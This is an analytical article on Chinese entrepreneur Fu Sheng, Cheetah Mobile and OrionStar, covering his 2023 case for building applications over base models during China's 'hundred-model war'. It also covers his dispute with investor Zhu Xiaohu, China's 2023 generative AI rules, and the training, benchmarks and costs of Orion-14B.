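# Fu Sheng on ChatGPT and China's "hundred-model war"

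## Fu Sheng and the rush to build Chinese models, 2022 to 2023

Fu Sheng (傅盛) is a Chinese software entrepreneur, the chairman and chief executive of the internet company Cheetah Mobile and the founder of OrionStar, which makes service robots. In 2023 he argued publicly that ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had opened a new technological era, and that most Chinese companies should build products on top of AI models instead of training their own. But at the time, Chinese internet giants, start-ups, universities and research institutes were together releasing several models of their own a month, a rush the Chinese press called the "hundred-model war" (百模大战).

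### From security software to robots

Fu worked in consumer software, first for the PC and then for the phone. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Fu Sheng*, he spent five years at the security company Qihoo 360 as general manager of its software group. There he led the team developing 360 Safe Guard, the product line at the core of Qihoo's business when the company went public. He joined the venture capital firm Matrix Partners China in 2008, ran his own start-up, Conew Image, from 2009, and merged it with Kingsoft Security in November 2010. The merged company took the name Cheetah Mobile in 2014 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 8 May that year.

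Cheetah Mobile had its big success abroad with Clean Master, an app that frees up space on a phone. The app launched outside China in 2012 and, by the company's own account, passed a billion downloads the next year. In 2016 Fu declared the company "all in" on AI, and that September he founded OrionStar, whose robots greet visitors, guide them around buildings and carry dishes in restaurants.

The overseas business depended heavily on Google, which distributed its apps and ran much of the advertising that funded them. In February 2020 Google removed nearly 600 apps from its Play store for showing advertisements out of context. *Google's Removal of Its Apps Cuts Cheetah Mobile's 1st Quarter Revenue* (Lv, 2020) reported that all 45 of Cheetah's apps were among them. The same month, Google disabled the company's advertising accounts, citing "invalid traffic" from apps that broke its policies.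 Cheetah Mobile (2020) stated that 22.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2019 had come from Google. Google rejected the company's appeal, according to TechNode's *What's to blame for Cheetah Mobile downfall* (2020). Revenue from Cheetah's overseas phone utilities fell 68.4% in the second quarter of 2020 (Cheetah Mobile, 2020).

Cheetah Mobile (2021) reported revenue of RMB1,559 million for 2020, down 56.6%. Part of the fall came not from Google but from selling games and taking a live-streaming business off the company's books. (An interviewer in Huxiu's *《封面》对话|猎豹移动傅盛：经验不值钱了，但年轻人正在崛起* (2026) said 80% of income had gone overnight, which is more than the filings show.) Fu described the result as a choice to leave overseas markets and concentrate on China and AI. The AI business was still small. It brought in RMB87 million in 2020, under 6% of the total, after its sales fell by more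 than a third.

Fu has a commercial interest in the case he made in 2023, because his companies sell applications, services and robots and do not depend on selling a frontier model. The most recent accounts, in a company release reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *Cheetah Mobile Announces Third Quarter 2026 Unaudited Consolidated Financial Results* (2026), show revenue of RMB241 million for the quarter. Just under half came from internet services, mostly software for PCs and phones. Advertising agency work and cloud services for businesses brought in a little over a quarter, and robots and related products brought in about the same. The robot business still loses money. The proportions were different in 2023, but the company was already in all these businesses, and OrionStar had by then shipped more than 60,000 robots.

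A firm of this kind uses models as inputs, so it gains when others spend heavily to build powerful ones and then sell access cheaply or give them away. When Fu told other companies to leave model-building to a few, he was recommending a market that would suit his own company. This does not make his argument wrong, and OrionStar later released its own model, Orion-14B, in 2024.

### Base models and applications

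A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The network is in effect an enormous formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine its output for a given input. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. ChatGPT's technology descends from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

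Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds the network a passage. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over billions of passages. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, which is why the finished model can answer questions, write and code.

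Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text itself contains the right answers. *"百模大战"抢滩智慧未来* (郜, 2023), a newspaper report on the hundred-model war, contrasted this with the smaller models of a few years earlier, which needed costly hand-labelled data and could each do only one task. With large models, the expense shifts to computing. *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (林, 2023) quoted a computing company's co-founder, who estimated that one training run of a GPT-3-class model would take a month on a thousand-chip cluster and cost over $12 million. GPT-3 was already three years old by then, and any failed runs would add to the cost.

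Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for a particular task or style. *大型语言模型行业图谱* (朱 and 刘, 2024) explains that OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model called GPT-3.5 with human feedback. People compared the model's answers, and the training then favoured the kind they preferred. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training but is more limited, since it mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned.

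Pre-training produces a general model, called a base model or foundation model, on which many products can be built. An application is a product that uses a model, its own or someone else's, to do a job for a user. A reception robot, for example, needs a language model to hold a conversation, but it also needs microphones, speech recognition, a map of the building and the customer's list of staff and rooms. Its maker can pre-train a language model, pay for a closed model that runs only on its owner's service, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and perhaps fine-tune it. Only pre-training requires the budget of a model company, and the dispute in 2023 was over whether most Chinese firms should spend that money.

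### How the hundred-model war began

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. Officially, none of them were in mainland China. OpenAI did not let people there or in Hong Kong sign up, although the Chinese authorities had not blocked the service, according to a Reuters story of February 2023 that The Jakarta Post ran as *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* (2023). OpenAI told Reuters, as quoted by AGBI, that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its technology there. Deccan Herald's version of the story adds that Tencent's WeChat, China's main messaging app, had shut down several ChatGPT-related programmes in December. Jiang thought ChatGPT unlikely to arrive because of China's strict rules on content, in *Amid China's AI investment fever, a debate*, an article on Fu's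 quarrel with the investor Zhu Xiaohu over start-ups' prospects.

So Chinese companies had seen the demand that ChatGPT created, and ChatGPT was not competing for their customers. Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Alibaba began testing Tongyi Qianwen with businesses on 7 April, the computer-vision company SenseTime showed its SenseNova models on 10 April, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek launched Spark on 6 May. Huawei, Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and Fu's old employer Qihoo 360 all had their own models by the end of the year. Tsinghua and Fudan universities also released models, as did more specialized companies such as the travel agency Ctrip, which built one for tourism, and NetEase Youdao, which built one for education.

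The name "hundred-model war" echoes the "thousand-Groupon war" (千团大战), a fight among Chinese group-buying websites at the start of the mobile internet era that very few of them survived. The comparison implied that few model makers would survive either, and it was common before Fu or anyone else made that prediction explicitly.

There were still serious reasons to build Chinese models. 郜 reported a consensus that China must make its own large models, and several city governments were offering support. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who started a model company that year, explained the business case in Cheng (2023), *China making headway in large-scale AI models*. He said that open-source models could not match the best models foreign companies kept for themselves, so relying on them would limit Chinese firms. Foreign owners might also stop releasing them, and a model trained abroad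 was risky to adapt to Chinese habits and law. These reasons support having some strong Chinese base models, but they do not show that the country needed a hundred.

On 28 May 2023, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a body under the science ministry, announced that Chinese organisations had released at least 79 large models with more than a billion parameters each. The figure was widely quoted. The breakdown by year in *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个* (塔兹鲁特, 2023), a French article in Chinese translation, does not support the suggestion, common in reports, that excitement over ChatGPT had produced these models.

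| Year of release | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to the end of May | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 79 | 96 |

Sixty of the 79 models date from before 2023, and nearly all of those from before ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), published in April, already covered a sample of 26 large Chinese models. ChatGPT increased the pace, from 28 models in 2022 to 19 in five months of 2023, or about 46 a year. It probably also increased the publicity.

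The count of 79 includes computer-vision and speech models, models that combine text with images, and specialised models for fields such as drug research and weather forecasting, so the number of Chinese rivals to ChatGPT was well below 79. The minimum of one billion parameters was also low, at less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But the count excluded all smaller models, and the institute said it was incomplete. A model could be included even if the public couldn't use it or it worked poorly.

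The details are also unreliable. Cheng places 38 of the models in Beijing, while Zhang (2023), in *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows*, places 28 there. Zhang also relays the finding that more than half of the models were open source and lists Ernie Bot among the most influential of these, though Baidu ran Ernie Bot as a closed service. The total is best treated as a rough measure of how many organisations had trained a large model.

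By October 2023 another tally had reached 238 models, according to *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后* (赵 and 刘, 2023), which also cites an analysis that found 45 general models and 145 for particular industries. Customers were much scarcer than models. In June, 林 found that even SenseTime, one of the best-known entrants, had disclosed only a little over ten clients for its large models. 林 also quoted a founder in the business who said that the dozen or so language models of the previous few months were all very similar.

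### The 2023 rules on public release

The government wrote its rules for generative AI while companies were launching their models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final text with six other bodies in July. The *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), took effect on 15 August. Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime and iFlytek had all presented their models by then, but "deep synthesis" rules, which cover AI-generated media and require companies to file their algorithms with the regulator, had applied since January (Latham & Watkins, 2023).

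Under Article 2, the new measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, pointed out this exemption for research and internal use. A company could therefore train a model, show it at a press conference and test it in its own offices without being subject to the measures. A private deployment, in which a customer runs a model on its own machines for its own staff, also appears to be exempt.

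A public service had to meet more requirements. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any general chatbot. Article 4 obliges providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion or separatism, along with violent, obscene and false content. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible, as a content producer, for what the model generates. If illegal output appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter. These duties are harder to meet for a chatbot that will talk about anything than for a robot that answers questions about a hotel.

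The rules also covered application companies. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative service, including through a programming interface, and Article 7 requires providers to use base models from lawful sources. The rules do not ban foreign models by name, but Article 20 lets the regulator have non-compliant services from abroad blocked, and OpenAI was not serving China anyway. A Chinese firm that wanted to build a consumer product without training a model therefore needed either a model that another Chinese firm had trained and cleared, or an open-weight model that it could get cleared itself. Fu's advice to build applications could work for most companies only if a few trained models instead.

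The procedure later favoured companies that took the advice. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which dates from April 2024 or later, sets out two routes. A company with a new model for public use has to submit a filing to the provincial office, which passes it to the national regulator. A company whose public application calls a model already on file only has to register the application.

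## The claim of a fundamental shift, and the quarrel with Zhu Xiaohu

Fu's advice to build applications made sense only if applications could earn money, and in 2023 the investor Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎) doubted that start-ups could earn much from them. Zhu, who also goes by Allen Zhu, is managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures. He was an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi, the food-delivery service Ele.me and the social app Xiaohongshu. Zhu and Fu both thought ChatGPT was a very large change, but they quarrelled over whether new companies would profit from it.

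### The exchange of June 2023

Few of Fu's posts from 2023 are still easy to find, but the view that large models marked a deep change was common in China before his quarrel with Zhu. In February 2023, 刘's *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* quoted an opinion that these models might matter as much as the mobile internet. Investors were queuing to put money into a start-up by Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, before its shares had a price. Li reports in *Fear of missing what?* that Zhu's colleague at GSR, Zhang Yutong, called large language models "transformatively innovative" and spoke of a trillion-dollar market. But few investors were paying. Li counted 34 completed deals in 2022 and only eight in 2023 by the time of writing.

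At a conference in Beijing that March, Zhu reportedly said that ChatGPT could be a curse for AI start-ups because it performed many of their functions better than their own products did (Shen, *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models*). The Chinese press condensed this into a headline that may well be harsher than the speech, telling founders to give up their fantasies of raising money for the next two or three years.

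Three months later Fu shared a report of the speech on WeChat. The retrospective *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?", 字母榜, 2026) quotes his comment in Chinese. Fu wrote that half of Silicon Valley's start-ups had begun around ChatGPT, and that "our investors" could still be so 无知者无畏, a stock phrase for people who are fearless because they do not know the dangers. Jiang translated it at the time as "fearlessly ignorant". Zhu was advising caution, so Fu presumably meant that he was not afraid of missing the change.

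The two then argued in their WeChat feeds. Zhu posted afterwards that people should not have blind faith in general-purpose models. He also said he had made more early investments than anyone else in China in "vertical" generative AI, meaning products for particular industries. So despite the insult, Zhu and Fu both backed applications, and both doubted that most Chinese start-ups should build base models.

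### How a model can absorb the products built on it

Zhu gave a fuller version of his argument in Huawei's *Small companies should embrace AI, says VC investor Allen Zhu*. The interview is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT plug-ins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. He started from the view that AI would soon do most white-collar work and that any company that did not adopt it at once would go out of business. He described a GSR-backed firm with a hundred employees, where one manager's job was to answer staff questions. ChatGPT learned the answers in two days, and the firm dismissed the manager.

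Zhu continued that because the model was so strong, "the value you can add to ChatGPT is very, very slim". A company could get most of the benefit by using ChatGPT directly, which left little for a start-up in between to sell. Established companies such as Uber were better placed because they already had customers and could connect their services to the model through a plug-in.

His argument works well against the products that were most fashionable when ChatGPT appeared. Li noted in *Words of wisdom* that some of the most valuable generative AI start-ups at the time made copywriting apps, which write marketing text for businesses. With a simple app for writing online product descriptions, the shop owner fills in a form, the app turns the answers into a carefully worded request, another company's model writes the text, and the app tidies it up.

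Suppose a shop owner needs four hours a month to get usable descriptions out of a general chatbot, and one hour with the tool. If the owner's time is worth 50 yuan an hour, the tool is worth up to 150 yuan a month more than the chatbot, and the start-up can charge 100. Then the model company releases a version that asks about the product without being told to and remembers the shop's style. The job now takes an hour and a half with the chatbot alone. The tool runs on the new model too, but the owner still needs an hour, mostly to check sizes and prices. Because the start-up's own supplier has fixed the weakness that the tool worked around, the tool is now worth at most 25 yuan a month more than the chatbot, and the start-up cannot keep charging 100.

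To survive, the tool would have to do something that a better model does not do by itself. It could connect to the shop's stock system and check sizes and prices, which would save the owner the remaining hour. It could record which descriptions led to sales and use that record to write new ones. Or it could handle approval and publication across several sales platforms, so that the shop would have to reorganise its work to stop using it. In each case a better model makes the tool more useful, because the text improves while the rest of the service is still needed. The same is true of OrionStar's robots, in which the language model is only one part.

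Zhu's later remarks fit this distinction. In 2025, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*, he dismissed AI applications as "shell wrappers" and said that lasting advantages came from deep integration into customers' work, a company's own hardware, intellectual property and specialised data. He wanted content products to focus more on editing and delivery than on generating text or images. That September, he said in *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors* (Liu, 2025) that many people pay for a new AI product in the first month and stop in the second. The writing tool could therefore sell well in its first month and still be failing.

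The same danger exists outside China and after 2023. *硅谷三分钟路演* (2026), a report on an evening of start-up pitches in San Francisco, found that nearly all of the twelve companies were selling a layer between AI and some existing product. It warned that a model maker could replace such a company by building in the same feature, unless the company had its own data or its customers' trust. One of them, Phantm, sends each request to a suitable model and shortens the accompanying text, which it says cuts costs by more than half. A model company could copy the shortening, but it has little reason to send its customers to a cheaper rival, so independence from any one model can also be worth money.

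But private data does not always help a start-up. Zhu told 饶 in *对话朱啸虎* (2026) that office agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, would certainly belong to the big technology companies. These companies already hold the organisation charts, old chats and company documents that an agent needs. A start-up could withstand competition from the model makers and still lose to the company that runs its customers' office software. This supports Zhu's original point about incumbents, at least in markets where they already store the customer's information.

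### Fu's reply, and the rematch of May 2024

Fu's June 2023 comment offered one piece of evidence, the number of new companies in Silicon Valley. He seems to have reasoned that American founders, who could use ChatGPT freely and knew it well, would not be building so many businesses around it if it left them nothing to do. If so, Chinese investors who stayed out would miss the companies that succeeded.

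The evidence is weak because Fu gave no source for "half", which looks like a figure of speech. Even an accurate count wouldn't show that the new companies would last, and many could have been thin writing tools like the one above. But the comment counts against the advice in the headline, which told founders to stop hoping for money at all. Some new companies will find work that nobody could automate before, and Zhu's own investments in products for particular industries suggest that he believed this too.

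Fu and Zhu resumed the argument on stage on 8 May 2024, at the 18th China Investment Annual Conference. Sina Technology reported that day that Fu said risk and return in technology rise together, and that an investor who looks only for easy gains will miss companies like Toutiao. Toutiao is the news app on which ByteDance, later the owner of TikTok, built its early business. Zhu had declined to invest in it, and Fu suggested that this was because he was looking for easy gains.

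The arithmetic behind this is sound. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty start-ups, and nineteen fail while one returns fifty times the investment, it ends with two and a half times its money. The nineteen failures matter little as long as the fund backs the one success. But if models absorb so many products that only one start-up in a hundred pays off like this, the fund gets back, on average, half of what it invested. Zhu's argument was about how likely a start-up was to succeed, and one famous success from the mobile era is weak evidence of that.

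Toutiao does show what Zhu's method can miss. According to 字母榜, he liked to test a product with a small sum before committing more. His first investments in Ele.me and Xiaohongshu were $250,000 each, and he backed Didi after its founder told him the company would make a profit at 20,000 rides a day. This approach works when a cheap early version can show whether customers will pay, but less well when a product needs years of technical work before anyone can judge demand, and base models are the clearest example.

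If Fu's point about risk holds, it also supports investing in base-model start-ups, even though he advised most companies not to become one. The two views are compatible because a fund can spread its money over twenty companies, while a company that trains a base model stakes much of its money on that model. Fu and Zhu discussed the subject again in October 2025.

### ChatGPT as a "victory of belief"

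Fu's fullest surviving explanation of why ChatGPT was new comes from a speech summarised in *猎豹移动傅盛:训练大模型就像“炼丹”*, a short news item on the investor site Moomoo. The item is undated but probably appeared between 7 June and 9 August 2024. A copy existed by the later date, and its post number is higher than that of Moomoo's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax*, which mentions company results released on 7 June. Fu could have given the speech earlier, but news of this kind usually appears within days, so the speech can't safely be treated as a statement from 2023.

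Fu called ChatGPT a victory of belief in technology rather than of technology itself. He said OpenAI had changed the way machines learn, believing that with enough language data a model would suddenly understand language and begin to speak, as a child does. He compared training to alchemy (炼丹), which is also Chinese engineers' slang for training neural networks, because nobody knows at the start what will come out and the work has to continue to the end. In his view, only a company that dared to believe and to spend could have made ChatGPT. He said the main difficulty in the hundred-model war was also belief, not technology.

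OpenAI's history supports part of this. The company released GPT-1 in 2018 with a little over 100 million parameters and GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion. GPT-3, released a year later, was more than a thousand times larger than GPT-1. Customers had shown little interest in the early versions. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Fu's former employer Qihoo 360, said in May 2023 that his first question for ChatGPT's makers would be why they kept going after the poor reception of GPT-1 and GPT-2. *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, by 张 and 杨, includes his interview.

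But the bet was less blind than alchemy. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published measurements showing that the average prediction penalty, the quantity that pre-training lowers, fell along a smooth curve as models grew. A model ten times as large had a penalty about a sixth lower, provided it had enough data and computing power. The company could therefore train small models and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying for it. OpenAI could not tell from the curve which useful abilities would come with better prediction, so it still needed something like belief about those.

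ChatGPT was the product of further training as well as size. 徐, a philosopher at Fudan University, lists supervised fine-tuning and a reward model among the steps that followed pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. The reward model is a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

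In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. 朱 and 刘 also conclude that human feedback took ChatGPT beyond what adding parameters could achieve. They list technical breakthroughs among the causes of its success, along with OpenAI's change of strategy, its funding and its computing power. Zhou's other question, also about technique, was how OpenAI had managed with only about 100,000 training questions between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, when many companies had used millions and got worse results. He thought this might be OpenAI's most important secret.

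The comparison with a child is misleading. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, thousands of times more language than any child hears, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and getting responses from other people. The shift seemed sudden partly because the public first encountered the technology through ChatGPT, four years after GPT-1.

*“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023), also by 徐, shares much of Fu's account of ChatGPT but is less admiring. It describes ChatGPT as older chatbot technology combined with deep learning, produced by "savage investment" in huge amounts of human text, without real scientific innovation. Fu and 徐 both give the main credit to money and persistence, and too little to the fine-tuning that made the model follow instructions.

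Fu's claim about the hundred-model war is weaker than his claim about OpenAI. In 2019 it took unusual conviction to spend heavily on larger language models. By the middle of 2023 it was clear that the approach worked, and dozens of Chinese organisations had models of their own, so belief was no longer scarce. They lacked the money and chips for very large training runs, and the skill to get good answers out of the finished model. Fu may have meant the willingness to keep spending for years without a return, which was certainly rarer than the willingness to launch a model. In that sense his speech is consistent with his advice, since a company without that willingness would do better to build something else.

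### Jobs and risk

Fu made his strongest dated claim about the depth of the change much later, in a late May 2026 interview. In 虎嗅网's *傅盛谈AI时代* (2026), he ranked AI with the steam engine as a technological revolution. He said AI would gradually replace skill-based work, but never people with "boss thinking" (老板思维), who start from a need and take responsibility for the result. He also said experience no longer protected anyone, citing administrative staff at Cheetah Mobile who had never learned to program but were now writing code that suited their daily work better.

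That example supports the point about experience, since the staff knew what they needed and AI supplied the programming, but it does not support "never". Somebody must answer for a result, but one person with good tools may be able to answer for work that once needed ten people, even if the other nine also had boss thinking. Zhu was blunter about who might lose when he told the story of the dismissed manager.

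Fu's known dated statements concern business and work, not regulation or safety. Zhou was more cautious in public. In the summer of 2023, he told a conference in Beijing that large language models were still unreliable and government bodies and companies should "keep LLMs in a cage", separate from their existing operations, and use them only as a "co-pilot".

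## Which models would survive, and the case for applications

Fu is not known to have predicted in 2023 which Chinese base models would survive, or how many. His closest dated statement is from 24 July 2023, days after Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model that almost any company could use commercially for free. Fu told Yicai Global that application developers would benefit first, because they could now offer their customers a language model cheaply. He judged the answers of the 70-billion-parameter version "already on par with ChatGPT 3.5", and said that many companies' heavy spending on models was losing its value as a result.

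Fu was forecasting which kinds of model would survive. If a free model is as good as one that cost its owner millions, the owner has to stay ahead of free models or earn the money back some other way. But Fu was comparing Llama 2 with a model that had been public for eight months, and OpenAI had been selling the stronger GPT-4 since March.

Wei Zhe, founding partner of the investment firm Jia Yu Capital, was more exact, saying that China would hardly have more than two winning models, as 林 reported in June 2023. In search and online shopping, the leaders had always ended up with 60% to 70% of the market. Wei expected AI to go the same way, since users bring data that improves the model, and a better model brings more users. Wei and Fu both thought most companies should stay out of base models, Wei because he expected the leaders to pull away and Fu because he expected free models to keep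 catching up. If Wei was right, application makers would have to buy from one or two powerful suppliers, a much worse position than the one Fu described.

Fu's forecast was still general a year later. In July 2024, he said that open and closed models should develop together and that neither would get so far ahead that the other could not continue (TMTPost, 2024). Kai-Fu Lee, by contrast, named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as Chinese survivors in Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025).

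### The argument and its weak step

Fu does not seem to have set out his case for applications step by step, but his statements from July 2023 to November 2024 fit together like this:

1. Training a base model is expensive.
2. Base models become alike, and free ones catch up with paid ones.
3. Business customers pay for finished work, and a model alone does not finish it.
4. So most of the value will go to whoever fits a model to a particular job.

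Much of this was common opinion in the summer of 2023. *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (Gao, 2023) reports a speech on 2 July in which Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 placed the real opportunity in the enterprise market. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in Wenhui Daily (2023) that a general model could solve 70% to 80% of the problems across a hundred uses but might not fully meet a company's need in any one of them. The shortfall matters because, if an assistant answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and nobody knows which 75, staff still have to check all 100.

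On an earnings call in June 2024, Fu said Cheetah's customers were not satisfied with a model that only answered questions about professional knowledge, according to Statement Dog's *Cheetah Mobile Inc (CMCM) 2024 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2024), a partly machine-translated transcript whose wording is only approximate. As a better alternative, he described an application that responds to a question about how to obtain a document by requesting an ID number and looking up the case in the organisation's own system. Training on public text does not give a model access to that system. Fu added that Cheetah's first project of this kind, for a public housing fund, had taken a long time, but that a second customer might need only two or three weeks.

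There is good evidence that a model alone was not enough, but weaker evidence that customers would pay well for the rest. Fu gave no profit margin for these projects and said Cheetah was still building showcase customers. The company's "AI and others" revenue had risen 62% in a year to RMB81 million, but this included revenue from robots that came with the purchase of OrionStar. Owners of models were also finding ways to earn money. A review of 2023 by the trade association BIIA named industry applications and the addition of models to cloud services as two bright spots for China's technology giants.

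The conclusion also depends on application companies having something scarce to offer, which the premises do not establish. Customers may pay only for finished work, but if fifty firms can finish it equally well, competition will push the price down towards the cost of the labour. Fu partly conceded this on the call, saying that hardly any company in so fierce a market could claim an insurmountable technical advantage. He attributed Cheetah's advantage to attention to detail and quick iteration with customers. Those strengths can sustain a good consultancy, but its costs rise with every project unless it can reuse most of the work, which is why the two or three weeks matter so much. Zhu's objection that a better model may absorb the product is a further problem.

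### Robin Li's version

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, made the same case from the seller's side. At an event in Shenzhen in November 2023, he called the constant redevelopment of base models "an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Li wanted millions of AI applications built on a limited number of large models, as phone apps are built on an operating system. He was taking a side in a public dispute. According to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, Chinese state media had been promoting the idea that many competing models would serve the country's ambitions, while some experts called the models redundant.

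A month before Li's speech, Baidu had launched Ernie 4.0, which it said could compete with GPT-4. If other companies had taken Li's advice, Baidu would have had fewer rivals and more customers. Li could still be right about the waste, but his interests differ from Fu's more than their slogans do. Cheetah uses other companies' models, so it gains from having many on the market. On the June 2024 call, Fu said he especially welcomed new models from start-ups, and he described the capabilities of large models as already in oversupply.

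Li's comparison with operating systems is also doubtful. An app written for one phone system needs rewriting for another, which ties developers to the system's owner. Language models take requests in ordinary language, and Fu said that upgrading a model barely changes the interface an application uses. Switching suppliers still takes testing, because two models can respond differently to the same request, but it is much easier than rewriting an app. If switching stays this easy, application makers can bargain with suppliers by threatening to leave, and the number of suppliers that survive matters less to them.

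### Orion-14B

In December 2023, Cheetah raised its stake in OrionStar to 35.17%. OrionStar released its own base model, Orion-14B, on 21 January 2024. Fu introduced the model in a keynote arguing that private models, which run on a company's own machines, were critical for business use.

The technical report *Orion-14B* (2024) describes a model with 14.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens. English and Chinese made up over 90% of the text, and Japanese and Korean over 5%. OrionStar began training on web pages and news, then added textbooks, academic papers and computer code. The model's prediction error on held-out documents fell noticeably when the mixture changed, which OrionStar took as evidence that the order helped. But it did not train a second model on the same text in random order, so the drop could mean only that the new mixture was closer to the test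 documents. For the chat version, OrionStar fine-tuned the model on 850,000 pairs of requests and answers, about 220,000 of them written by its own annotators.

Orion-14B did well for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, it scored 69.9, against 67.9 for Alibaba's Qwen-14B and 55.0 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, it scored 72.9 to Qwen's 71.7. Fourteen people compared answers to 3,562 questions without knowing which model had produced them. Orion's chat version won 1,172 comparisons and lost 899, while Qwen's won 1,101 and lost 869. Orion had a clearer lead in Japanese and Korean, where it beat Yi-34B, a model more than twice its size. Those languages were useful to OrionStar because demand for its delivery robots was growing in Japan and South Korea.

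These results only partly support the premise that models become alike. Orion and Qwen were nearly interchangeable, which is unsurprising because OrionStar, like many other developers, had copied most of its design from Llama 2. But other models of about the same size were well behind, and larger ones were ahead, with Yi-34B scoring 76.3 on MMLU and GPT-4 scoring 83. However, *Why developing countries should look to China to leapfrog into LLM markets* (Ma, 2024) describes the performance gap between models as narrowing quickly.

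Test scores can also make models look more alike than they are. OrionStar showed this when it trained a copy of Orion-14B on another 200 billion tokens, including material that resembled the test questions without repeating them exactly. The copy's C-Eval score rose from 72.9 to 92.7, and its MMLU score from 69.9 to 85.4, above GPT-4's, but it became slightly worse at predicting recent text from the internet. A weak model can therefore match a strong one on tests, and a customer has to try both on the actual job to tell them apart. This helps Fu's case, since application companies do that kind of trial.

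OrionStar's marketing went further than the report, promising a "hundred-billion-parameter effect" in *Orion-14B Unveiled* (2024). The general tests do not support this claim, although a mid-sized model may match a much larger one on a narrow task when an application supplies the right company documents.

### What the model cost

A standard estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For Orion-14B, this gives 6 × 14.4 billion × 2.5 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²³ operations.

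OrionStar trained on 88 of Nvidia's H800 chips, each of which processed 4,000 to 5,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 2.5 trillion tokens take between 139,000 and 174,000 chip-hours. The formula then implies that each chip ran at 35% to 44% of its rated speed, which is normal for training, so the two methods agree. The table uses a rent of $2 per chip-hour and the same efficiency for both models.

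| | Orion-14B | 100 billion parameters, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 139,000–174,000 | 965,000–1.2 million |
| Rent | $280,000–350,000 | $1.9–2.4 million |
| Time on 88 chips | 66–82 days | 15–19 months |
| Memory for the parameters, at 16 bits each | 29 GB | 200 GB |
| Memory after compression by 70% | 8.6 GB | 60 GB |

Developers usually train a larger model on more text as well. If the text grew in proportion to the parameters, the larger run would cost about 48 times as much as Orion's, or $13 million to $17 million.

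The rents in the table are far below the $12 million that the computing company's co-founder quoted to 林 for a GPT-3-class run. Training GPT-3 took about one and a half times as many operations as training Orion-14B, so renting OrionStar's chips for it would have cost roughly half a million dollars. The co-founder's estimate works out to almost $17 per chip-hour, so it probably included buying some of the equipment.

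Besides rent for the final run, the company pays for trial runs, data and, above all, staff. Cheetah's operating loss, excluding share-based pay, grew from RMB42 million in the first quarter of 2023 to RMB66 million a year later, which its finance chief attributed mainly to investment in language models. The increase, about $3.3 million for one quarter, is roughly ten times the estimated rent, but it also includes the cost of salespeople and engineers who joined with OrionStar.

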